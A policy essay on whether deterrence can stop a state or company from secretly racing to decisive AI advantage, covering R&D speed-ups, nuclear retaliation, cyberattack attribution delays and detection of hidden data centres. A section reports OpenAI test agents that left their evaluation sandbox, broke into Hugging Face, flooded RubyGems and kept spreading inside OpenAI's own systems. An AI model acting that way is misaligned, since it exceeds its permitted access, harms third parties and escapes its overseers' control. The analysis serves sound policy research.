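The laboratories' accounts of how much AI is speeding up AI research differ. In August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, with people still involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work. Yet by late November,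 Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind was calling recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both of Google's statements could be true, because if research gets harder as a field matures, AI may be doing a great deal of work just to keep progress on its old trend.

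The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted. But if coding takes up 40 per cent of a research team's time, even instant, perfect coding would make the team at most 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60 per cent of the work would take as long as before.

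In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not surprised by METR's findings, only that other people were. Even so, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and warns against plans that work only if it comes that year. That estimate seems about right for a leading company working openly at full speed, which is what all these forecasts describe. A hidden project with fewer chips and staff would normally take longer, unless it began with a stolen model.

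### From automated research to much stronger AI

The next milestone in the AI Futures Project's scheme is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of reaching it before 2028, which would be within months of the automated researcher. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, that predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a "software-only singularity", a runaway process in which AI keeps improving AI software on a fixed stock of chips.

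Whether AI research done by AI keeps accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of the total research done so far yields m doublings in the quality of AI software, and that AI does research at a rate proportional to its quality. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/m − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months. If m is 2, the next four take about 4.2, 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months, so all five take about 17 months. If m is 0.7, each takes about a third longer than the last, and all five take nearly five years. An outside observer would see the same six-month first doubling in both cases.

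Real projects also have to train each new model before they can use it. The AI Futures Project added this step to its model in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and very fast takeoffs became less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also adjusted the simulations by hand. To allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of, he gave each simulation a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum between the automation of coding and AI that outperforms experts. He also capped many of the slow simulations at two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. These adjustments are guesses, but they show where the forecasters think the model is weakest.

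The group's older scenario, *AI 2027*, gives a similar length. It placed the whole passage from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that actual progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the passage would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 per cent, which would turn the scenario's 12 months into 16. Six months to two years is a fair working range for this stage, with a long tail in case m turns out to be small.

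### From stronger AI to power that rivals cannot answer

Some military problems are mainly searches for an idea that a computer can check cheaply. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives codebreaking, the design of shaped explosive charges and new methods of identifying undersea vehicles as examples. It estimates that a small team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking widely used codes by factoring large numbers. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. A violator might finish this kind of work during the second stage or soon after it.

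A method of identifying submarines still needs sensors in the water, and a missile defence still needs interceptors. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought distinguish the software loop from an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build more factories and more robots. Such growth can be very fast by historical standards but slow compared with progress in software. Automated factories that doubled their capacity every year would take more than six and a half years to grow a hundredfold. If they doubled it every three months, they would take about 20 months.

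Armed forces also take time to absorb new technology. In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that testing, changes of doctrine and rehearsals would take much longer than the technical breakthrough, especially for an operation with no room for error. He added that rivals could see a state filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, and would have time to respond. But they might not notice if it got much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected.

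A violator can gain a decisive advantage before any of this hardware is working. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI has some capability, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. The last comes closest to the date that matters for deterrence. If AI-run defences made a project immune to sabotage while its factories were still being built, preventive action would already be much harder, though rivals could still punish the violator in other ways.

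How soon a violator could gain a decisive advantage depends heavily on its route. In a hypothetical case, a project that needs 12 months for the first stage, 9 for the second and 15 for the third would take three years. If it instead started with a stolen model that already automates research, it would skip the first stage, and if it aimed for a cyberweapon, the third stage might take only three months. The project would then take one year, even though the takeoff in the second stage would still last nine months.

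### Would nuclear retaliation survive?

To put a violator entirely beyond punishment by a nuclear-armed rival, a lead in AI would have to threaten the rival's ability to retaliate. In the interview with Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani, also of the Carnegie Endowment, described three ways to threaten it: destroy every weapon in one strike, disable the networks that carry orders to the weapons, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever is left.

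Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will soon make a disarming first strike possible. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, with a great deal of distortion. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could confuse it by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Mobile missiles are more exposed because AI is already good at tasks like searching satellite images for trucks, but netting, decoys and faster vehicles are cheap countermeasures. The attacker also can't rehearse a first strike against the real target.

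The attacker needs almost perfect results because, as Winter-Levy notes, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has 12 submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 46 per cent. If the attacker's chance rises to 99 per cent per submarine, the chance that at least one survives is still 11 per cent.

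This calculation does not apply to an attack on command networks, because one flaw might let the attacker silence every submarine at once. Lalwani and Winter-Levy regard such an attack as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent a response. A defender can guard against it without knowing which flaw the attacker has found, by isolating command systems from other networks and making retaliation possible even if no new orders arrive. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed.

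Generous and colleagues are less confident that the present forces will last. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Weapons planners have assumed that science would advance at a predictable pace, but AI has already made some progress much faster than past trends suggested. At the 1994 to 2016 rate of progress, predictions of protein structure would not have reached their present accuracy until the 2070s. If methods of defeating submarines improved as abruptly, a replacement would arrive far too late. Generous and colleagues would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate, including designs that the United States developed but chose not to deploy, though they admit that this could start an arms race.

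Their dates for submarines and warheads overstate how long a defender needs to respond, since it can build decoys and change patrol routes much faster. The danger is greatest where the defender does not know that anything has changed. On this evidence, a violator could not count on disarming a large submarine force within months of developing very strong AI, unless it found a common flaw in the command system. Over several years, its chances depend on whether the defender adapts as fast as the violator improves, a comparison Winter-Levy considers critical.

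Even if a state's arsenal survives, the threat to use it must be believable. Winter-Levy describes contests between nuclear powers as depending on a "balance of nerves", in which threats work best when they protect a state's territory or the survival of its government. Suppose the violator puts the chance that its rival's forces survive at 90 per cent, and the chance that the rival would fire surviving forces over a computing project at 2 per cent. It would then estimate the chance of nuclear retaliation at 1.8 per cent. Surviving weapons much more reliably limit what a violator can do with its lead. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and still cannot dictate to it on matters the Russian government considers vital. In the deterrence condition, a secure arsenal may therefore do more to lower G, the value of the advantage, than to raise s, the residual share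 of punishment.

### A race without a second strike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the opposite view of retaliation and works out what follows. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, worth V to a winner who takes everything. Deployment costs I and goes safely with probability π. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe costing C. If the loser gets nothing, the expected payoffs are

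leader: πV − (1 − π)C − I

follower: −(1 − π)C.

The catastrophe term C appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large C is. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)C]/π. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

If I = 10, π = 0.5 and C = 100, the thresholds are 20 and 120. At V = 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. A worse catastrophe raises the upper threshold but not the lower one, which widens the range of V where this happens.

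Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not attack survives. The payoff from waiting is then about zero, and the higher threshold applies, which rises with the losses a war would cause. Tan argues that the AGI race has no credible threat of a second strike, because the winner dominates the loser in every domain.

The model assumes that the loser could not inflict harm after a safe deployment, but the case for submarines and isolated command systems is a reason to doubt this. If the loser could still inflict harm worth sP, the first threshold would rise by sP, for example from 20 to 120 if sP = 100.

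The cancellation also requires a rival who will deploy anyway. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, which suits a race already under way. But the higher threshold applies to a government that breaks an agreement while others keep it, because complying would avoid the catastrophe altogether. If the government believes the others are cheating too, it faces the same choice as in Tan's race, and the danger of the technology will not deter it.

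### Followers, theft and diffusion

Tan's result weakens if the follower keeps a share of the prize. In the same example, the threshold for racing rises from 20 to 40 if the follower gets a quarter. If the follower gets half, the leader has no reason to race, because it gets no more than the follower and has also paid for the deployment.

How much a follower can keep depends on how far behind it is. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones in August on one composite benchmark. It adds that the true gap is probably wider, since no known Chinese model matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If progress were ten times faster than its historical pace, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at the historical pace. Generous and colleagues think that a gap of several months could give the leader a massive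 strategic advantage.

A lead in software has to last long enough for the leader to turn it into power. Suppose the third stage, building new weapons, takes 18 months and the follower is four months behind. By the time the weapons are ready, the follower has had 14 months with AI as good as the leader had when it began to build them. The follower may still be weaker, but it has had time to work on countermeasures, and it only needs to keep some ability to hurt the leader. So a close follower delays a decisive advantage and may prevent it altogether. This protection is weaker when the weapon is software that the leader can use within the four months.

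Theft can help the follower close the gap. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies. Methods also spread through published papers, openly released models and researchers who change jobs. But theft also helps violators, because a secret project that steals a model can skip the first stage. Tighter security at the leading laboratories therefore lengthens the time a violator outside them needs to gain a decisive advantage. It may shorten the time for a violator inside one, because followers would find it harder to catch up by stealing its work.

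An agreement can remove this protection. If everyone else has stopped work, a violator has no rival close behind it, and the others have to restart their projects after they discover the violation.

### What the violator believes

The violator's estimate of its timetable may be better informed than the punisher's, because the people running a laboratory see unreleased models and internal figures of the kind that Anthropic redacted. But they may be wrong about the third stage, because building AI gives them little insight into the physics of the ocean or a rival government's resolve.

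A violator's belief that its advantage would be decisive can matter even more than when it expects to gain that advantage. Suppose the threatened punishment equals the prize and the response has a one-in-five chance of arriving in time. A timely response denies the violator the prize and imposes the full punishment. If the response is late and the advantage is decisive, the violator gains the whole prize and escapes punishment. If the response is late but the advantage is not decisive, it gains a fifth of the prize and suffers four-fifths of the punishment. The violation is then worth attempting if the violator thinks its advantage has more than about a 53 per cent chance of being decisive. A violator who wrongly puts that chance at 80 per cent will go ahead, and will learn of its mistake from the rival's surviving submarines only after deterrence has failed. Decoys, dispersed forces and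 hardened command systems therefore deter better if potential violators know that they exist.

A state is more willing to race when it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. In Tan's example, if a state thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of deploying safely and its rival has a 40 per cent chance, the threshold for racing falls from 20 to zero. It would then deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from deploying first. Convincing such a government that its rival has stopped may do more than threatening to punish it.

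A punisher cannot know which of the following cases it faces, so it has to allow for the first even if it thinks the others are more likely.

| Time to advantage | What would make it so | Residual punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months | The project starts close to automated research, software improves rapidly, and the decisive weapon needs few new factories or sensors | Near zero if command networks fail. Otherwise a nuclear threat that the violator may not believe |
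| A year or two | AI advances as quickly, but the advantage depends on deploying sensors, missile defences or new weapons | Substantial at first, then shrinking as deployment proceeds |
| Never decisive | Followers stay close, or rivals adapt quickly enough to preserve retaliation and other means of pressure | Most of it, so late punishment can still deter if the punisher remains willing |

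## How long it takes to name the culprit after an attack

The violator's timetable has to be compared with the total delay. Identification is the part of that delay with the best public record, because governments have been publicly attributing computer attacks for more than a decade. The dates of these cases give a rough idea of how long a capable state needs to name a culprit who wants to stay hidden. But nearly all the cases involve attacks that the victim noticed and attackers who had struck before.

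### From traces to a name

*Attribution* (Bendiek and Schulze, 2021), a study of European sanctions written for the German research institute SWP, describes how specialists usually identify an attacker. They collect network logs and fragments of malicious code from the affected machines, compare them with the tools and habits of known groups, and form competing hypotheses about who did it. Their confidence tends to grow as they gather more evidence.

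The FBI compared the malware used against Sony with earlier North Korean malware and found similar lines of code and encryption methods, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*. Internet addresses written into the Sony malware had also been in contact with known North Korean infrastructure, and the tools resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI said Sony sped up the investigation by reporting the attack within hours.

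All of these clues depend on the culprit's past activity. They can also mislead, because hacker groups reuse each other's code and an attacker can plant false hints, such as another country's language settings. False hints delay the investigation even when investigators eventually see through them. When hackers took the French broadcaster TV5 Monde off the air in 2015, suspicion first fell on Islamic State. Bendiek and Schulze note that investigators later classified the attack as a Russian false-flag operation. To learn who gave the order, governments use intelligence, such as intercepted messages or access to the attacker's own network, and judgements about who had a motive.

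In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The spores belonged to a laboratory strain called Ames, which narrowed the search to the laboratories that held it. The FBI gathered more than a thousand samples of the strain and tested them for rare genetic variants found in the letters, but scientists had to develop the tests during the investigation. The results led to a flask at an army laboratory in Maryland. Several people had access to it, so the FBI still needed ordinary detective work to settle on one of them.

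The anthrax investigation spent years on the wrong man. The attorney general publicly called the scientist Steven Hatfill a "person of interest" in 2002, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million in 2008. That year prosecutors named another scientist, Bruce Ivins, as the culprit, a week after he had killed himself. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

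### Private confidence and public blame

The WannaCry case shows that a government can privately identify a likely culprit months before it publicly blames one. The worm began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 150 countries, according to ODNI's *Homeland Security Advisor Tom Bossert Discusses Global Ransomware Attack*. Within days, security researchers pointed out code that it shared with earlier North Korean malware. By mid-June, about a month after the attack began, American newspapers were reporting that the National Security Agency had linked it to North Korea with moderate confidence. The White House formally blamed North Korea on 19 December, about seven months after the attack began (IELR Blog, 2017).

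Some of those six months may have gone into raising confidence from moderate to high. But Bendiek and Schulze write that a state that knows the culprit may keep quiet to avoid a quarrel during a political crisis, to protect a source, or because it fears retaliation. It can also confront the culprit privately through diplomatic channels.

Some responses don't require naming the culprit publicly. A government that plans to sabotage a project, or to warn its owner privately, needs to convince only itself of who was responsible. But other would-be violators may never learn of a secret response, so it does little to deter them.

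Sanctions that several governments must agree on take longer still. The European Union imposed its first sanctions for computer attacks in July 2020, more than three years after WannaCry. Bendiek and Schulze explain that each member state attributes attacks for itself, that only a few have the technical and intelligence capacity to do it, and that they hesitate to share what they know. All the governments then have to agree before the EU can impose sanctions, and the people sanctioned can challenge the decision in court, where secret intelligence is of limited use. Only six of the 27 members publicly endorsed the 2020 sanctions against Russia. The sanctions added no punishment for some of the Russian officers listed, because they were already subject to the same travel bans and asset freezes under earlier sanctions.

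After WannaCry, an American agency acting alone identified the culprit in about one month, a formal American accusation took seven months, and a European penalty took up to 38 months. To judge whether a response would arrive in time, a planner first has to decide which of these the response requires.

### Five well-known cases

The table gives the American government's first formal accusation against a specific culprit and its first public penalty tied to the attack. Other governments sometimes named a culprit sooner. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya on 1 July 2017, days after the attack, and Britain's security minister blamed North Korea for WannaCry that October.

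| Attack | Began | Noticed | Culprit named | First penalty | From notice to naming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax letters | 18 September 2001 | 4 October 2001 | 6 August 2008 | None, as the suspect was dead | 6 years 10 months |
| Sony Pictures | About September 2014 | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 | 2 January 2015 | 25 days |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | Same day | 19 December 2017 | 6 September 2018 | 7 months |
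| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Same day | 15 February 2018 | 15 March 2018 | 7½ months |
| SolarWinds | By September 2019 | December 2020 | 15 April 2021 | 15 April 2021 | 4 months |

NotPetya was a destructive program disguised as ransomware. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, and it spread around the world. In the SolarWinds case, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in an update to widely used network software and used it to spy on American government departments. The delay for WannaCry and NotPetya is measured from when the malware spread, although the attackers must have spent time preparing.

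Attribution was by far the quickest in the Sony case. The FBI accused North Korea less than four weeks after the attack came to light (DW, *FBI formally accuses N. Korea of hacking Sony*, 2014). Two weeks later, the White House announced sanctions on three North Korean organisations and several individuals (Sillers, *Obama imposes new sanctions on North Korea in response to cyberattacks*, 2015). The United States apparently had unusually good access to North Korean networks, so attribution might take longer for other governments or other culprits.

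In the SolarWinds attack, detection took a very long time but identification was quick. The attackers were inside for at least 15 months before a security company, itself a victim, noticed them. American agencies called the operation "likely Russian in origin" on 5 January 2021, about three weeks after its disclosure. The formal accusation came in April, on the day the new administration had sanctions ready. The official date in such a case partly reflects how long the penalty took to prepare, so adding a separate response time would count some of the delay twice.

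The total delay was about four months for Sony, under nine for NotPetya, almost 16 for WannaCry and at least 19 for SolarWinds. If these had been attempts to gain a decisive advantage that needed 12 months from the start, the response would have come in time only for Sony and NotPetya. The totals also understate how long a penalty takes to have an effect, because they stop when a government announced it, and an asset freeze on a North Korean programmer may never affect him.

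Nobody handling these cases thought that a delay of a few months would leave them unable to respond. A government that feared this would probably skip some of the consultation and act on its private judgement. It seems a reasonable guess that a state with good intelligence and a familiar opponent would be privately confident of the culprit about a month after noticing an attack, and would make a formal accusation four to eight months after noticing it. A state already in conflict with the culprit may speak within days, as Ukraine did. The anthrax investigation suggests that these estimates shouldn't be applied to an unfamiliar culprit. Ivins had no record of earlier attacks to compare with the letters, and he worked among the experts the FBI was consulting.

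A large state making a secret bid for a decisive advantage would use agencies whose methods its rivals have studied for years. But a company, or a small group inside a government, might attack only once, and investigators would have no record of its methods.

### A larger sample and its biases

Five famous cases are a small sample. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research consortium, records thousands of attacks and the public statements that blame someone for them. According to its *Attribution Tracker*, most attributions come within four months of an incident's start, but a significant number come much later, some after 50 months or more. Attackers' claims of responsibility and leaks by officials come sooner, while official accusations and criminal charges take longer. Joint statements by several states are very rare.

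Four months from the start of an attack is shorter than most of the delays in the table, largely because the tracker includes every kind of attribution. A security company's technical report counts as a quick attribution. So does a ransomware gang claiming an attack to frighten its victim into paying, but nobody racing for a decisive advantage would claim an attack early.

The sample also leaves out the cases that matter most for deterrence. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) draws on publicly available information, so it misses attacks that nobody discovered or that victims kept secret. EuRepoC's *Codebook* (2023) excludes failed attempts unless the attacker got into the network. Governments also choose which culprits to name, and SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* notes that public attribution has focused on sabotage more than on other operations. A violator stealing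 a model or building one in secret would try to avoid the kind of disruption that makes sabotage hard to overlook.

Leaving out attacks that were never attributed or never discovered can make attribution look much quicker than it is. Suppose 100 attacks are recorded and 90 are eventually attributed, 50 of them within four months. Most of the attributions are then quick. But if another 50 attacks were never discovered, the chance that an attacker is named within four months is 50 in 150, or one in three. A violator deciding whether to go ahead cares about that lower figure.

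EuRepoC also finds that attribution has become faster over time. Part of this improvement may be real, since security companies now publish far more technical evidence than they did in 2010. But attribution of recent incidents will look fast in any such dataset, because the slow attributions have not happened yet. If half of all attributions took two months and half took 24, the true average would be 13 months. But among incidents that began within the past year, only the two-month attributions would have appeared, so the average would be two months. To tell real progress from this effect, a researcher would have to compare the share of each year's incidents attributed within the same fixed period, say 12 months.

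### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person directing them to. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could hack, and the agents left the test environment to look for the answers elsewhere. The dates are unusually precise because both companies published accounts.

The compromise of Hugging Face's systems ran from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but did not name a culprit. The company did not know which model powered the agents, or whether it was hosted by its developer or available for anyone to download. Four days later, press coverage such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an agent.

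OpenAI published its account in a technical report in August. The company had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, asking, as a worried customer, whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

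Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the compromise, or ten to the public announcement, which matches the Wall Street Journal's account as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. That is faster than any of the American accusations in the table. But the culprit's own staff did much of the investigating and then took the evidence to the victim. Each company had part of the evidence, and they resolved the question within a day by comparing what they had. A government running a secret operation would have received the same internal alarm and destroyed the files instead of sharing them.

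When runaway software carries out an attack, late attribution prolongs the danger as well as delaying any penalty. Hugging Face could expel the intruder without knowing who it was, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. On 19 July, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face had ended, the agents were still gaining access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI halted the evaluations shortly after investigating an alarm raised that day, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible.

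OpenAI also had earlier chances. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to agents from the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the weakness it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, before the people in charge of incident response understood how the agents had been communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. An organisation can have all the relevant facts for weeks before anyone with the authority to act connects them.

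#### Activity that surfaced in September

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) carries a 16 September Reuters report of an earlier episode. The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller had found that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI said its August report had disclosed the event, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what the company had described. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence of a breach in May or of a link to the July intrusion.

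Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching this behaviour in May could have prevented the larger incident. It might have, although the decision of 27 June suggests that OpenAI could also have noticed the behaviour and carried on.

Another attack was public knowledge for four months before anyone publicly identified the culprit. On 11 and 12 May someone flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with more than 2,000 packages. RubyGems noticed at once and closed registration for four days. Security companies gave the campaign a name but could not work out its purpose, since the packages were collecting documents that British local councils had already published. On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced the attack to OpenAI. According to Claims Journal, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's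 employees learned of their AI's role only from this outside work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI described the agents' tasks as benign in its response.

The clues were visible from the start. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed it as their author. But anyone can type those letters, so alone they could as easily have been an attempt to frame OpenAI. Willison (2026), in a commentary on the RubyGems findings, was more persuaded by the resemblance to another episode, in which agents had misused abandoned wikis. OpenAI had already confirmed that episode as its own. Investigators could make the comparison only after that second case came to light, much as the FBI had needed earlier North Korean attacks to interpret the Sony attack.

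The consequences were also slow. By mid-September, two months after OpenAI had named itself as the culprit, 15 American state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face incident, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *再添新线索* (2026). The request is a step towards a possible penalty.

### Does AI shorten investigations or multiply suspects?

AI sped up one part of the work at Hugging Face. The company's security software used a language model to pick out the signals that revealed the intrusion. Its staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They lost some time because the commercial models they tried first refused to process real attack code, so they switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines. Other defenders can avoid this delay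 by preparing such a model in advance.

But although this analysis established what the intruder had done, Hugging Face still could not say who it was. If AI had cut the NSA's first month of work on WannaCry to a day, the United States would still have taken about six months to make its formal accusation, unless better evidence also made officials more willing to speak.

AI agents also remove some of the clues that investigators rely on. Skill used to narrow the list of suspects, because few groups could run a long intrusion through several systems. A downloadable model can now supply much of that skill to people who lack it. Motive is a weaker clue too. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets, not looking for anything a human attacker could sell. Kitts and colleagues used detection software to show that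 a machine had written the RubyGems packages, but they could not identify from this who was operating it.

AI can keep an investigation from taking longer as the number of suspects grows, because it lets a team examine them in parallel. If ruling out a suspect takes two weeks, a team working alone, one suspect at a time, needs eight weeks for four suspects and 40 weeks for 20. With AI, the extra suspects add no time, and access to evidence then limits the team's speed. The search also draws in bystanders. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July, ten days after the two companies had identified the source, Hugging Face had to correct its account of the third parties involved.

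The records AI companies keep of what their models do are probably the most useful new evidence. If an attacker rents a hosted model, the company that runs it may be able to identify the customer within days by comparing the victim's logs with its own. The RubyGems case shows that a company can hold such records for four months without making the match, so victims would need a quick way to request a check, and regulators may need the power to require one. An attacker that runs a downloaded or stolen model on its own chips leaves no such records with another company. A state or company trying to gain a decisive advantage would almost certainly have enough chips to do that.

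## How long a hidden AI project could go unnoticed

A project that builds powerful AI in secret and attacks nobody is harder to find than an attacker, because no victim reports it. Whoever finds such a project usually learns who owns it, so nearly all of the attribution delay is the time taken to detect it. No list of exposed AI projects exists to show how long detection usually takes, so the evidence comes from chip counts, studies of what satellites and power records can reveal, an attempt to model a secret project, and the history of secret nuclear programmes.

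### Which signs appear first

| Sign | When it first appears | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing chips | Before or during the build-up | Sales records show who bought a chip, not where it is now |
| Construction and equipment orders | During the build-up | The activity stops once the site is finished |
| Staff movements and leaks | From the build-up onwards | Few people need to know, and fewer once AI does the research |
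| Power use and waste heat | In operation | Many ordinary sites have similar loads |
| Spies and intercepted messages | At any stage | Nobody can predict when they will succeed |
| Unexplained capabilities, new weapons or factories | When the owner uses the results | Usually too late to stop the project |

A site's visibility depends mostly on its size, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. A program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one.

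That threshold comes from a single analysis by outside researchers, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. It also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

Power records are limited evidence of a hidden data centre. Data centres draw a steady load, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. A government may also be able to power a site without using the public grid. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart point out that some naval reactors already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. They also estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each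 year. After three years at that rate, a new 10-megawatt site would hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, so searching only for large power loads gradually becomes less useful.

A hidden AI site is easier to detect while it is being built than once it is running. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied an extreme case, a training site of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would need 150 to 200 megawatts, yet its heat would probably not show at the surface except in calm, shallow water. Building it would require shipyards able to make large pressure vessels, which only about 14 to 17 countries have, and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which carry tracking transponders. Teague and colleagues consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place compared with land, mainly because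 large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, but hidden sites on land probably follow the same pattern.

Plans sometimes leak before there is anything to photograph. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* cites a Bloomberg report that local authorities in western China had approved sites for chips that the United States bars companies from selling to China. About 80,500 of the chips were meant for one state-owned data centre. The example is encouraging but limited, because local officials had approved the buildings openly.

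### Why the build-up matters most

Suppose a project spends 12 months building its site and another 12 months running it before gaining a decisive advantage. If identification and response together take 8 months, the project has to be detected within its first 16 months, as in the earlier timeline. Detecting it halfway through construction would leave 18 months to act, but detecting it halfway through operation would leave 6, which is too few.

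The monthly chances of detection in this table are invented. They assume that each sign is independent of the others.

| Sign | Chance per month during the build-up | Chance per month in operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | 3% | None |
| Missing chips | 2% | None |
| Power use | None | 1% |
| Leaks | 1% | 1% |
| Other intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| At least one sign | 6.8% | 3.0% |

During the build-up, the chance that no sign is noticed in a given month is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.932. The chance of staying hidden for n months is 0.932ⁿ, which falls below one half in the tenth month, so the median detection time is about 10 months. Construction, the strongest sign, would take 23 months to give an even chance of detection on its own, if it went on for that long.

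The chance that the project has been detected is 57 per cent by the end of the build-up and 62 per cent by month 16, when the response window closes. When the project succeeds at month 24, there is still a 30 per cent chance that nobody has noticed it.

If the violator already has a suitable building and a stock of chips that nobody is looking for, it can skip the build-up and needs only 12 months, so the response window shrinks to 4 months. With a constant 3 per cent monthly chance of detection, the chance of detection in time falls from 62 per cent to 11 per cent. The median detection time is 23 months, nearly a year after the project has succeeded. Construction helps the searchers because it is visible and because it delays the violator.

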